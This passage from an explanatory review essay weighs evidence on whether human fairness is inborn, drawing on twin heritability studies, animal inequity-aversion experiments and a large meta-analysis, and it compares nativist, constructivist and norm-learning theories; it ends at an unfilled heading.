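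Family background matters less consistently. Norwegian 15-year-olds from poor and less educated families were more likely than their peers to split two other people's unequal earnings equally. But when their own money was at stake, they gave away about the same share as everyone else. So upbringing may affect which rule people think is fair, but not how much they will give up for it.

### What twin studies found

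People within a society also differ from one another, and studies of twins can estimate how much of this variation is due to genes. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

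Björn Wallace and his colleagues applied this method to the ultimatum game, using twins from the Swedish Twin Registry. Their paper, *Genetics and Ultimatum Game* (2007), reports that the lowest offers identical twins would accept were significantly correlated within pairs, whereas those of fraternal twins were not. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for at least 40% of the variation. Team member David Cesarini told MIT News (2007) that genes appeared to be much more important than shared influences such as upbringing.

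The failure to find a correlation between fraternal twins is only weak evidence that none exists. If genes account for 40% of the variation and upbringing for none, the simplest genetic model predicts a correlation of 0.4 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins. A study with 100 fraternal pairs would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time. Estimates based on comparing the two correlations are therefore imprecise unless the sample is large. The method also assumes that identical twins do not have more similar experiences than fraternal twins in ways that affect the result. If identical twins stay in closer touch as adults and pick up each other's attitudes, the method wrongly attributes the resulting similarity to genes.

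In 2009, Cesarini and his colleagues published a study of roughly 900 Swedish twins who could donate money to charity. Genetic differences accounted for about 20% of the variation in giving, half the figure for rejections. Neither task measures fairness alone. A responder may reject a low offer out of anger, and a donor may give out of pity, so a genetic influence on either behaviour could work through temperament.

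The search for particular genes has been less successful. *The influence of dopaminergic gene variants on decision making* looked at genes involved in the brain's dopamine system, and *Association Between Polymorphism (5-HTTLPR) of the Serotonin Transporter Gene and Behavioral Response* compared variants of a serotonin gene in 441 adults playing for yen. A study of 441 people has an 80% chance of detecting a variant only if it explains at least about 1.8% of the differences between people. Single variants usually explain far less than that for complex behaviour, so a positive result from such a study is quite likely to be false.

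Genome-wide studies scan variants across all the chromosomes, so researchers don't have to guess which gene matters. Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues (2012) did this for political attitudes and several economic preferences, including fairness. Common variants together seemed to explain about half as much variation as twin studies attribute to genes, which partly supports the twin results. But the influence was spread over many genes with small effects, and Benjamin and colleagues concluded that most published single-gene studies of such preferences had been far too small.

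### Why heritability doesn't tell us whether fairness is inborn

Wallace and his colleagues point out, in a passage quoted in *The Ultimatum Game* (2007), that heritability concerns genetic variation around average behaviour, so it gives no direct evidence of how evolution produced the average. The average and the variation need separate explanations. Wallace and his colleagues did not claim to have shown that fairness is inborn.

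Suppose that everyone in country A learns from other people that a responder should insist on 40% of the money. Half the population have genes for a quick temper, which raise this threshold by 5 points, and the other half have genes for a mild temper, which lower it by 5. Independently of their genes, half have had experiences that raise the threshold by 5 points and half have had experiences that lower it by 5. This produces four equally common kinds of people:

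| Genes | Experience | Threshold in country A | Threshold in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +5 | 50% | 30% |
| +5 | −5 | 40% | 20% |
| −5 | +5 | 40% | 20% |
| −5 | −5 | 30% | 10% |

The variance of the thresholds in country A, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, is 50. Genes contribute 25 of this, so heritability is 50%, even though people learned the 40% standard entirely from others. If the standard were instead inborn and identical in every human, the thresholds in country A and their heritability would be the same. A twin study there could not show whether the standard is learned or inborn.

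In country B, the genes and the range of personal experiences are the same, but custom sets the standard at 20%. Heritability is again 50%, although genes explain none of the 20-point gap between the countries. Real twin studies in Sweden have the same limitation. All the twins grew up with Swedish schools and customs, so the effects of what those schools and customs have in common cannot appear as differences between families. Growing up in Sweden rather than China could therefore have a large effect, even though the studies found that upbringing matters little within Sweden. A twin study of Swedes also cannot show whether genes contribute to the gap between the two countries.

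The gap between A and B doesn't rule out an inborn basis either. Perhaps everyone is born with a tendency to insist on 30%, and custom raises this by 10 points in A and lowers it by 10 in B. This would produce the same eight thresholds as a standard learned from scratch. So would an inborn ability to learn local rules, which House and colleagues propose.

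## Do other animals object to unequal pay?

Experiments on animals might show how old the sense of fairness is, which twin studies and surveys can't do because they compare people with one another. If monkeys protest when a companion gets more for the same work, the reaction could be much older than human culture. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published the first experiment of this kind in 2003, and it became one of the most famous in the study of animal behaviour.

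### Cucumber and grapes

Brosnan and de Waal tested five female brown capuchins, small South American monkeys that often share food. Each monkey sat next to another female, separated by mesh. Brosnan gave a monkey a small stone and held out an open hand. If the monkey returned the stone within a minute, she received a piece of food. The partner went first, and they alternated for 25 turns each. The monkey under study could earn only cucumber. The capuchins ate cucumber readily, but when they could choose, they picked grapes at least nine times out of ten.

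The four conditions differed in what happened on the partner's side. Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn't Fair, and It's Not Just Sour Grapes* gives the completion rates in the table.

| Condition | Partner's side | Trades the monkey completed |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Partner trades a stone for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequality | Partner trades a stone for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | Partner gets a grape for nothing | 20% |
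| Food control | No partner; Brosnan puts a grape in the empty compartment | Significantly fewer than in the equality condition |

The monkeys refused to return the stone in about half of the failed exchanges, and refused to take or eat the cucumber in the rest. Some threw the stone or the food out of the cage. Males had shown no such reaction in preliminary tests.

The food control weakens the case that the monkeys objected to unequal pay, because a monkey on her own also refused more often, though she had nobody to compare herself with. Brosnan and de Waal reported significantly more refusals in the effort control than in the food control, but no such difference between the inequality condition and the food control. They relied instead on how refusals changed over the 25 turns of a session, falling when the compartment was empty and tending to rise when a partner was eating the grapes.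 Five monkeys are too few to establish this pattern, because the test Brosnan and de Waal used gives a p-value of about 0.06 even if all five change in the same direction.

Other laboratories soon tried the method on other species. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) lists chimpanzees, marmosets, tamarins, dogs, rats, mice, parrots and members of the crow family among the animals that reacted to inequity in at least some studies. The chimpanzee results were inconsistent. Brosnan and her collaborators found a reaction to inequity in 2005, only in males in 2010, only in females in 2014, and not at all in 2015.

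### Envy or disappointment?

A monkey who has just seen a grape may find cucumber disappointing, whoever gets the grape. Experimenters can test for this by putting the grape in an empty cage, as Brosnan and de Waal did, or by holding up a grape before each trade and then giving both animals cucumber. If the comparison with a partner matters, animals should refuse more often when the partner gets the grape than in either control.

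In 2006, Roma and colleagues suggested a related explanation. Brosnan and de Waal had used the same monkeys as subjects and as partners, so a monkey might have refused cucumber because she had earlier been given grapes. Roma's group tested eight capuchins who never switched roles, and these monkeys refused much less often, as Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) recount in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*. Brosnan and de Waal then reanalysed part of their own data and found no sign that earlier grapes had made a difference.

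They also joined Megan van Wolkenten in a larger experiment with 13 capuchins in 2007, which Live Science's *Monkeys Fuss Over Inequality* describes. In a control condition, the experimenter held up a grape before giving both monkeys cucumber. The monkeys again refused more often when a partner got the grape, and Fletcher (2008) accepted that this ruled out Roma's explanation.

In a 2006 study, Juliane Bräuer, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello found that chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans refused *less* food when a partner was getting something better. The chimpanzees also begged from the experimenter, as if they expected to get the better food next. Brosnan objected that Roma's monkeys and Bräuer's apes had not worked for their food, and that animals react to unequal pay only when they have earned it. To address this, Bräuer and her colleagues had apes of three species trade tokens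 in a 2009 study, and again found no effect.

### A person or a machine

All of these explanations leave out the person handing out the food. A chimpanzee may be annoyed with someone who could have given her a grape and chose not to, regardless of what anyone else gets. Engelmann, Clift and colleagues tested this in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* (2017) by replacing the person with a machine.

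Nine chimpanzees each had to take a tool out of an apparatus and put it back to get food. Once a chimpanzee removed the tool, either a person or the machine put the worse food within her reach and dropped the better food into a trap. On the other side of the apparatus, the better food went to a partner or to an empty room. The chimpanzees refused 26.1% of the time when a person distributed the food and 2.4% of the time when the machine did. They refused most often when a person distributed the food and there was no partner.

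Each chimpanzee dealt with only the person or only the machine, so the 26.1% and 2.4% figures come from two very small groups. The comparison between having a partner and being alone is more reliable because every chimpanzee experienced both. That comparison is also the evidence against inequity aversion, which predicts more refusals when a partner is present.

Titchener and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12 long-tailed macaques. Monkeys who got their food from a person typically refused 25% of it when alone and 16.7% with a partner, compared with 4.2% and none for those who got it from a machine. In a later control, the partner received the same poor food as the subject, and refusals were rare even when a person handed it out. Disappointment with the person doesn't easily explain why refusals were rare, since the better food was still on display. But the person never reached for the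 better food, so the monkeys may not have expected to get any.

Bonobos may be different. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, repeated Bräuer's token experiment with six bonobos and combined the results with her original bonobo data. The odds that a bonobo would complete a trade were about three times higher when its partner got the same food than when its partner got better food. Bräuer's original analysis had pooled bonobos with chimpanzees and orangutans, which may have hidden this difference. However, the experimenter handled the better food only in the unequal condition, so the bonobos may have been reacting to that.

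The same six bonobos took part in a version of Engelmann's experiment. They refused most often when the machine gave the better food to a partner, which disappointment with a person can't explain. But when a person handed out the food, a partner's better food didn't make them refuse more, though it seemed to in the token experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this. Only three bonobos were in the machine group, so the machine result is weak evidence that the species dislikes inequity, but a good reason to test more bonobos.

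### Refusing cucumber is not like rejecting an offer

Even if monkeys do refuse because a partner is getting grapes, their behaviour differs from a rejection in the ultimatum game. A person who rejects 2 dollars out of 10 loses 2 dollars, but the proposer loses 8, and they end up equal. A capuchin who refuses cucumber gets nothing while her partner still eats the grape, so refusing leaves her further behind.

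In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α measures how much the monkey dislikes having less than her partner. Suppose that cucumber is worth 1 to her and a grape is worth 4. If she accepts the cucumber, she is 3 behind and her utility is 1 − 3α. If she refuses it, her partner still has the grape, so she is 4 behind and her utility is −4α. Accepting is better by 1 + α, so the more she dislikes having less, the more reason she has to eat the cucumber. In the children's inequity game, by contrast, pulling the red lever takes away both children's sweets, which leaves them equal.

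Joseph Henrich, who ran the ultimatum game in small-scale societies, questioned in 2004 whether the capuchins were inequity averse, and Brosnan and de Waal defended their interpretation in *Fair refusal by capuchin monkeys* (2004). A refusal could still be a protest. A monkey who throws cucumber at an experimenter might get better food next time, or might just be angry. But she is protesting to the person who feeds her, and she could do that without caring about her partner.

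Human rejections aren't purely about other people either. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, cite an experiment in which adults rejected unequal offers more often from a person than from a computer, but still rejected many of the computer's offers, even though nobody would have received the larger share. Unlike the animals, though, humans also react to the partner. According to Ritov and colleagues, studies using much the same procedures as the animal experiments found that people responded to what a partner received, over and above their own disappointment.

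### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

An ultimatum game for animals avoids this problem, because a responder who refuses also deprives the proposer of food. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, ran one with 11 chimpanzees. The proposer chose between two trays of raisins and pulled one halfway. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat. If the responder left it for a minute, neither got anything. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder (8/2), and the split on the other varied.

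| Other tray (proposer/responder) | Proposers who chose 8/2 | 8/2 offers that responders rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% |
| 8/2 | no real choice | 11% |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% |

People reject an 8/2 offer most often when the proposer could have chosen 5/5, and least often when the only alternative was 10/0. The chimpanzees showed the opposite trend, though the differences were not significant. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees accept whatever they can get and are not sensitive to fairness.

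A responder who understood the game should never have accepted a 10/0 offer, yet the chimpanzees accepted 56% of them. Jensen and colleagues say that chimpanzees find it hard not to pull. In separate trials where pulling brought them no food, they held back only about 64% of the time. This explains why they accepted offers of zero, but it also weakens the main result, since a chimpanzee who objected to an 8/2 offer would have had to resist the same urge with two raisins in front of her.

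Proctor, Williamson and colleagues, including Brosnan and de Waal, make this criticism in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* (2013) and add that people also accepted most offers when they had to wait a minute to refuse. Their own version of the game used tokens instead of trays. One token stood for an equal split of six pieces of food, and the other gave the proposer five and the responder one. The proposer passed a token to the responder, who could hand it to the experimenter so that both got their food.

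When the partner had no part in the exchange, all four proposers preferred the selfish token. When they needed the partner's cooperation, all four chose the equal token more often, and two chose it significantly more often than chance. Children aged 3 to 5 made a similar shift. Proctor and colleagues conclude that human fairness has a long evolutionary history.

But no responder, chimpanzee or child, ever refused an offer, and nobody had taught them that they could. The proposers may have expected a refusal, since one responder sometimes spat water at her partner or hit the mesh between them. Or, as Proctor and colleagues acknowledge, the proposers may have been more generous because they were working with someone. The experiment is evidence that a few chimpanzees change what they offer when they need help, but not that a chimpanzee will give up food because an offer is unfair, as responders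 do in the human game.

Other experiments have found little sign that apes object to unequal shares. In *Theft in an ultimatum game* (2012), Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues let proposers steal from the responder's portion. Chimpanzees and bonobos regularly stole, and responders still accepted any offer above zero. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (2021), Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano found that apes do reject unequal offers when they have another option, and that proposers then offer more. This could be plain bargaining, because a selfish ape should also turn down an offer if it can do better elsewhere.

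### Pooling 60,000 decisions

Most of these experiments tested a handful of animals, so their conflicting results could easily be due to chance. Ritov and colleagues asked for the original data from 30 eligible publications and analysed 23 studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They preregistered their main analysis. In every study, an animal worked for a reward and either accepted or rejected it.

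They counted a trial as a rejection if the animal didn't take the food or didn't do the task, such as returning the token. They also labelled each trial as unequal or not, and as disappointing or not. A trial was unequal if a partner was present and got better food, or got the same food for less work. A trial was disappointing if the experimenter handled better food or the partner ate some. A trial with a grape placed in an empty cage was therefore disappointing but not unequal. The statistical model allowed the effect to vary between species, studies and individual animals.

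The model's estimates are in log-odds, which are hard to picture, so the last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean for an animal that otherwise refuses 10% of the time.

| Comparison | Estimate (95% range) | 10% refusals would become |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal trials against all others | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 12.6% (9.7 to 16.1%) |
| Disappointing trials against all others | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 15.7% (11.0 to 22.4%) |
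| Unequal trials against other disappointing trials | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 10.0% (7.0 to 13.6%) |

The top row shows the preregistered test, which found no significant effect. The range only just includes zero, though, so a moderate effect is still possible. The test is also a poor measure of how animals react to unequal pay compared with equal pay, because "all others" includes trials in which a grape was visible but no partner received a better reward. If animals also refuse in those trials, the measured difference shrinks.

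The bottom row is much more informative because all of its trials involved some better food, which leaves only the effect of a partner doing better. The estimate is almost exactly zero, which is strong evidence against a large effect across these species in general. However, Ritov and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, and it used only 17 of the studies.

An average over 18 species could hide a reaction that occurs in only a few, so they repeated the analysis for the species that earlier studies had reported as inequity averse, for the primates among them, and for chimpanzees and capuchins separately. None of these groups showed a significant effect. The capuchin estimate is imprecise, though. In the comparison with other disappointing trials, it is based on 30 monkeys, and if they refused 10% of the time in those trials, their refusal rate under unequal pay could be anywhere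 from 8.7% to 20.3%. The pooled data therefore neither support nor refute Brosnan and de Waal's original claim about capuchins.

Separate analyses of unequal food and unequal work also found no effect. Ritov and colleagues did not test whether sex, age, hunger, personality or how long two animals had lived together mattered, and said that doing so would take an unfeasibly large dataset. Brosnan's supporters can fairly object to this omission, since only females reacted in the first experiment. But if males react in one study and females in the next, chance is a simpler explanation than a different rule for each group. The analysis did not include seven eligible studies, but only one of them had reported a positive result, so including them would probably not have changed the conclusion.

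Brosnan and de Waal both shared data for the meta-analysis, and Brosnan commented on a draft. In *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* (2023), she writes that some other species do respond negatively when a partner gets a better outcome. Radovanović's bonobo study, published the year after the meta-analysis, is the best new evidence for her view. But *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* (2025), a study of capuchins, reports that the inequity results seem to depend on minor details of the experiment or housing, whereas repeated experiments have confirmed that capuchins tend to repay shared food.

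### What the pooled studies left out

Ritov and colleagues excluded all the dog studies because they measure how many times a dog obeys a command before it stops. Dogs that get nothing give up sooner when a partner gets food than when they are alone. McGetrick and Range (2018) argue in *Inequity aversion in dogs* that disappointment with the experimenter can't fully explain this, because in both cases the experimenter fails to reward the dog. But seeing another dog being fed may make a dog expect food, so that comparison alone doesn't show that dogs object to inequality.

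The analysis also left out experiments in which animals choose between two distributions, as rats did in one study, or work together to get food. Fairness should matter most when animals cooperate, because they have produced the food jointly and may need each other again, whereas a capuchin rewarded by a human has no such relationship to protect.

The pooled studies also didn't test whether animals dislike being ahead. In the first capuchin experiment, the monkey with the grape didn't react, CBS News reported. Brosnan says there is limited evidence that apes respond to getting more than a partner. In a different task, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2017) found that nine chimpanzees showed no aversion to unequal distributions and cared only about getting as much as possible, whether or not a partner was involved. Children in the same study did object to inequality.

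### Would a uniquely human trait have to be learned?

Even if no other animal has a sense of fairness, the human one could still be innate. Chins, for example, are inborn, though humans are the only living primates that have them. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated millions of years ago, which is long enough for new inborn traits to evolve. Ritov and colleagues suggest that humans may differ from other animals because they depended heavily on one another and evolved under pressure to cooperate. That explanation would make their null result compatible with an innate human sense of fairness.

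Even a positive result would not show that the human sense of fairness is innate. Brosnan's capuchins had at least two years' experience of trading with people, and they could have learned what to expect from a trade. If capuchins disliked inequity and chimpanzees didn't, the trait might have evolved separately in capuchins and humans, since chimpanzees are much closer relatives of ours. Strong evidence of inequity aversion in chimpanzees and bonobos would make a shared inheritance more likely, but we would still know little about how much human children have to learn.

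## Which theory of the origin of fairness fits the evidence best?

"Fairness is inborn" can mean three things. Inborn content is a concept or principle that children have before they learn anything about dividing things up, such as the idea that similar people should get similar shares. An inborn bias makes fair rules easier to learn than unfair ones. An inborn motive is a feeling that pushes people to act, such as distress at unequal treatment.

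Each theory predicts a different reaction from a girl whose family always gives the eldest child the biggest slice of cake. If the content of fairness is inborn, the first uneven division she sees will seem odd to her. If only a bias is inborn, she will accept the family rule, but more slowly than she would have learned a rule of equal slices. If only a motive is inborn, she will cry when her brother gets a bigger slice than hers, but won't care how two strangers divide theirs.

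Each claim needs its own evidence. How infants react when other people divide things is evidence about content, and what children give up when they get a smaller share is evidence about motive. To test for a bias, researchers would have to compare how fast children learn fair and unfair rules.

### Inborn principles and a moral grammar

Surian, Parise and Geraci make the most explicit case for inborn content. They propose that infants have a core concept of justice, and they take its features from a sixth-century code of Roman law that defines justice as the constant will "to render to each his due". On their account, justice is impartial, because it means applying a rule instead of playing favourites. It requires an agent, since a flood can be bad but not unfair. It is obligatory, so people can demand it. It usually comes up when people have conflicting claims.

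Surian and colleagues think infant studies support impartiality and agency but only weakly support obligation. They suspect that conflict is a typical setting for justice and not part of the concept, but no study has tested whether infants connect fairness with conflicting claims. Some of the evidence on impartiality doesn't involve distributing goods. In one experiment, two puppets asked for help with a box, and toddlers looked longer when the helper answered one at once and kept the other waiting than when both waited equally long.

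Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues propose four inborn principles: fairness, avoiding harm, supporting one's group and respecting authority. Their fairness principle is that people should treat others as they deserve, which covers equal shares of a windfall, rewards that match effort and punishment for disobedience. Surian and colleagues suggest that their concept of justice fills a gap in this theory, since an infant can't expect people to act fairly without some concept of acting fairly.

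Under the theory of moral grammar, children are born with something less specific. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, modelled the theory on Noam Chomsky's, in which children are born with a universal grammar that lets them learn any human language. A moral grammar would let a child break a scene down into agents, intentions and outcomes, and so pick up the local morality quickly. The theory combines some inborn content with a strong bias in learning. Its supporters have mostly studied when people think harm is permissible, and Surian and colleagues say that extending it to fairness will take much more theoretical work.

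### How much would a child need to see?

The main argument for a moral grammar is the poverty of the stimulus, which Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, still treats as a basic element of the approach. Its premises are that young children make complex moral distinctions, for example between deliberate and accidental harm, and that their experience contains too little information for general-purpose learning to produce those distinctions. If both are true, the missing information must be inborn.

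Critics dispute the premise about experience. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, point out that people feed and comfort infants from birth, so nearly all social life is morally relevant experience, and an infant who had none "would not develop at all". The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes adds that adults reveal their attitudes without meaning to teach, through casual remarks and emotional reactions. Her *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024) cites research in which Western parents looking at a picture book with their children brought up fairness more often when explaining why one should help members of one's own group than why one should help outsiders.

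The equality rule is also very easy to learn. Suppose a toddler watches an adult divide four biscuits between two children at each of three snacks. There are five possible splits, from 4–0 to 0–4. An adult who picked splits at random would have a 1 in 125 chance of dividing the biscuits equally all three times (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5), while an adult following the equality rule would do so every time. If the toddler began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, they should favour the equality rule by 125 to 1 after seeing three equal splits.

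This is Bayesian reasoning, in which a learner judges each hypothesis by how well it predicts the examples. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have used it to explain subtler features of morality, such as why people assume that whatever a rule doesn't forbid is allowed.

Nativists can object that the biscuit calculation assumes the toddler already considers "equal shares" a possible rule, and doesn't consider "the red plate gets two" or countless others. Nichols's learners also start with concepts such as agent, intention and cause. And the toddler sees only what adults do at three snacks, so must still learn that they *ought* to do it. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is therefore weak for an innate equality rule and somewhat stronger for an innate idea of obligation, though children also get evidence about obligation when adults scold a greedy child.

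### Why evolution might have favoured fairness

*A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) traces fairness to competition for partners. Suppose strong foragers each contribute 8 kilos of food to a joint trip and weak ones contribute 4. Two strong foragers bring home 16 kilos and can take 8 each. A strong forager and a weak one bring home 12. If the weak one insists on half, the strong one gets only 6 and would do better to leave for another strong partner. To keep her, the weak one must let her have 8, so they divide the food 8 to 4, as the merit rule requires. Two equally good foragers will divide their food equally, because either can leave if the other demands more than half.

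On this theory, natural selection favoured people who care about fair division because those who take too much lose partners and those who settle for too little lose food. The result depends on partners being easy to replace. If the strong forager would lose the equivalent of 2 kilos by finding a new partner, she will accept 6 kilos, and the merit rule no longer holds.

In *From partner choice to equity*, Warneken (2013) supports the general approach but argues that it doesn't explain why human morality differs so much from that of other primates. He also thinks that setting merit aside to help people in need is an essential part of human fairness. In the foraging example, a hungry partner who brings in 4 kilos has no more bargaining power than a well-fed one who does the same.

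Michael Tomasello's theory emphasizes people's need for partners more than their ability to leave them. In his account, early humans came to depend on hunting and foraging together, so partners had a stake in each other's welfare and came to see each other as equally deserving. According to Surian and colleagues, Tomasello and his co-authors think children come to understand fairness at around three, through working with others. On this view, people mind an unfair share more for the lack of respect it conveys than for the missing food. If so, humans would inherit the ability and the wish to collaborate, and develop a sense of fairness from them.

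Neither theory settles how much of the sense of fairness is inborn. If greedy people lose partners, a child can learn that on the playground, even if natural selection has not produced an innate preference for fairness.

### Building fairness from experience

Constructivists used to think that fairness developed slowly. Blake (2014) summarises the classic timetable, in which children endorse equal outcomes no earlier than five or six and recognise merit and need at around 11 or 12. The infant findings don't fit this timetable. Today's constructivists mostly accept that infants react to unequal division, but they deny that these reactions amount to moral judgments.

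Dahl and Killen define morality as norms about other people's welfare, rights, fairness and justice that people regard as binding. By that definition, morality begins at three or four, when children call acts wrong and cite these concerns as reasons. Children interpret the rules around them and sometimes object to them, rather than just absorbing them. Their idea of fairness also keeps changing. Three- and four-year-olds give equal amounts to a rich character and a poor one, while five- and six-year-olds give the poor one more.

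Jessica Sommerville applies constructivism to infants and thinks that everyday sharing helps to create their expectations of fairness. Surian and colleagues reply that changes with age fit both theories, because they don't show whether infants learn through general-purpose or specialised mechanisms. They are right, but the same point limits what they can conclude from how early these expectations appear.

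Elizabeth Spelke is a more surprising critic of inborn morality, because she is a leading nativist and co-wrote the 1998 paper on moral grammar. Her *Precis of What Babies Know* lists six systems of core knowledge, covering places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry, and none of them is moral. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) calls a system innate if it already works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things it applies to. She argues that moral evaluation fails this test because infants' evaluations of helpers develop gradually, with negative ones often appearing before positive ones.

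She also argues that core knowledge builds on perception, whereas morality depends on intentions, which nobody can see. Someone who pushes a climber uphill may be helping him or getting him out of the way. Spelke (2013) suggested that children develop moral evaluation by combining their knowledge of agents with their knowledge of the social world, much as they combine other core systems when they learn to count. According to *Core morality?* (2023), she thinks the systems for agents and for social beings don't exchange information before 10 months.

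Hamlin (2024) replies in *Evidence for core social goal understanding (and, perhaps, core morality)* that much younger infants understand social goals, meaning they can see one character as trying to benefit another. Hamlin is right about this if four- and nine-month-olds really prefer a distributor who tried to be fair and failed, but so far only one research group has reported that preference.

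The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further than Spelke and argues that culture teaches morality by training emotions. For example, a boy who grabs the last biscuit gets a scolding or a cold look, and after this happens enough times, he feels bad at the thought of grabbing. Prinz's theory is that thinking grabbing is wrong consists of having that learned feeling.

### Does culture supply the rules, or the ability to follow them too?

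Joseph Henrich and other theorists of gene–culture evolution agree with Prinz that people learn the content of their norms, but think that evolution shaped how they learn it. Once human groups had norms, people who broke them suffered for it, so natural selection favoured good norm learners. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* reports that these theories usually include inherited shortcuts, such as a tendency to copy prestigious people. In the most detailed model, by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, one mechanism detects signs of a norm and infers the rule. Another stores the rule and produces the urge to obey it and to punish people who don't. In this model, people are born with a bias towards learning norms and a motive to follow them, but neither is specific to fairness.

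Heyes argues that people learn even the ability to think about norms. She compares it to reading, which is important and widespread but much too recent for humans to have evolved a special mechanism for it. In her theory, small children comply with norms through the ordinary learning they share with other animals. A toddler hands over a toy, gets a hug and does it again. Unfamiliar behaviour makes people uneasy and therefore less friendly, which discourages rule-breaking even if nobody has a rule in mind. Later, conversation with adults and peers teaches children to think about what is allowed, required or forbidden.

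Heyes's best evidence is that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group usually listens to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said it wasn't allowed. If the children had a specialised norm detector, it ought to have distinguished a habit from a rule. If Heyes is right, an infant from a family that divides things evenly may react to an uneven split mainly because it is unusual.

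### What each theory predicts

Some theorists have not taken a position on every point, so parts of the table are based on the mechanism they propose rather than on a published prediction.

| Theory | When fairness appears | Role of experience | Differences between societies | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core concept or principles | First year | Extends an early expectation to harder cases | Same start, different applications | Unclear |
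| Moral grammar | Before children could have learned it | Selects the local version | Limited by the grammar | Little or nothing, as with language |
| Partner choice | Unclear | Shows who contributes and who can leave | Merit matters everywhere | Possible where animals choose partners |
| Collaboration | Around age 3 | Children must work with others | Shared core, local norms added later | Absent in other apes |
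| Constructivism | Expectations around age 1, judgments at 3–4 | Essential | Moderate, since social life is similar everywhere | Unclear |
| Combined core systems | After about 10 months | Needed to combine the systems | Possible from early on | Absent |
| Trained emotions | Once adults start to correct children | Decisive | Large | Absent |
| Inborn norm learning | Local rules during childhood | Supplies the rules | Large, but people learn in the same way | Absent |
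| Learned norm learning | Habits early, explicit rules later | Supplies the rules and the ability to reason about them | Large, including in how people think about norms | Shared habits, no explicit rules |

Infants look longer at 2:0 splits than at equal ones at 9 and 10 months, which favours inborn principles over theories in which children must first collaborate or argue with their peers. Infants start to notice 3:1 splits at 12 to 15 months, and constructivism and combined core systems explain this as well as inborn principles do. The collaboration theory correctly predicts the age at which children make explicit judgments about fairness, but not the age at which they start to expect it.

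The evidence on experience does little to show which theory is right. In one study, children with siblings expected equality earlier, but in others siblings made no difference. Meristo and Zeidler's finding that Samburu infants looked longer at equal splits would be strong evidence for the role of experience, but it is based on very few infants.

Differences between societies are the best evidence for the two theories of norm learning. Children's sharing becomes more like that of local adults in middle childhood, and children in eight societies responded to new norms in much the same way. Trained emotions could produce the differences but don't explain why children in different societies learn so similarly. Partner choice fits the evidence less well, because adults in Bangladesh, Tanzania and Malawi divided pay quite equally even when one worker had produced more. But it can explain why people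 who trade more make better offers to strangers, since they have more possible partners to win or lose.

The animal results fit every theory that makes fairness uniquely human, whether it says that fairness is inborn or learned.

### Which claims survive?

The evidence counts against an inborn equality rule that needs no support from experience. Children in several societies accept a larger share than their partner, and adults differ widely in the inequalities they accept. A vaguer inborn principle remains possible. Surian and colleagues suggest that the universal principle may be to treat like cases alike and different cases differently, with each culture deciding which differences matter. This fits the adult evidence, but it predicts much less than an equality rule does, because it is also consistent with a family giving the eldest child the most cake.

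The evidence for an inborn motive depends on who gets less. People in every society tested refused smaller shares, as we would expect if people were born disliking having less than others, though such refusals need not reflect fairness. Dislike of having more than others appeared in only some societies, so it looks more like something people learn. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, found that people can pick up either dislike by learning about other people's preferences, so even a dislike found in every society tested can be influenced.

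*Time pressure increases children's aversion to advantageous inequity* reports that Canadian children objected more to getting the larger share when they had to decide quickly. This seems to favour an inborn dislike of having more, because if fairness were a learned rule that held back a selfish impulse, hurrying should have made the children more selfish. But well-practised habits are fast too. In a related experiment on cooperation, quick decisions were more cooperative than slow ones among American adults but less cooperative among Indian adults, which suggests that local habits affect what comes to mind first.

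The motive to punish unfairness may also be weaker than it appears in economic games. Heyes cites studies in everyday settings which found that people in Western countries seldom give something up to punish a stranger's wrongdoing when nobody is watching. In an economic game the experimenter is always watching, so some of the punishment may be an attempt to look good.

The theory that fairness comes from an inborn bias has held up best, partly because it makes few predictions that could turn out wrong. The most direct evidence for it is that children followed a norm against selfishness more readily than a norm against equal sharing, though their upbringing could also explain this.

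The gene–culture theory fits the evidence best if we add an early tendency to notice who gets what and a dislike of getting less than others. It explains why norms differ so much even though children learn them in such similar ways. It fits only slightly better than Heyes's theory, because children with the same general-purpose learning abilities would also learn different norms in similar ways. Researchers could compare the two theories by teaching children a rule about sharing and an equally complicated pattern that has nothing to do with people. If children have a specialised system for learning norms, they should learn the sharing rule more easily, even after allowing for their greater interest in people.

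### The best reply on each side

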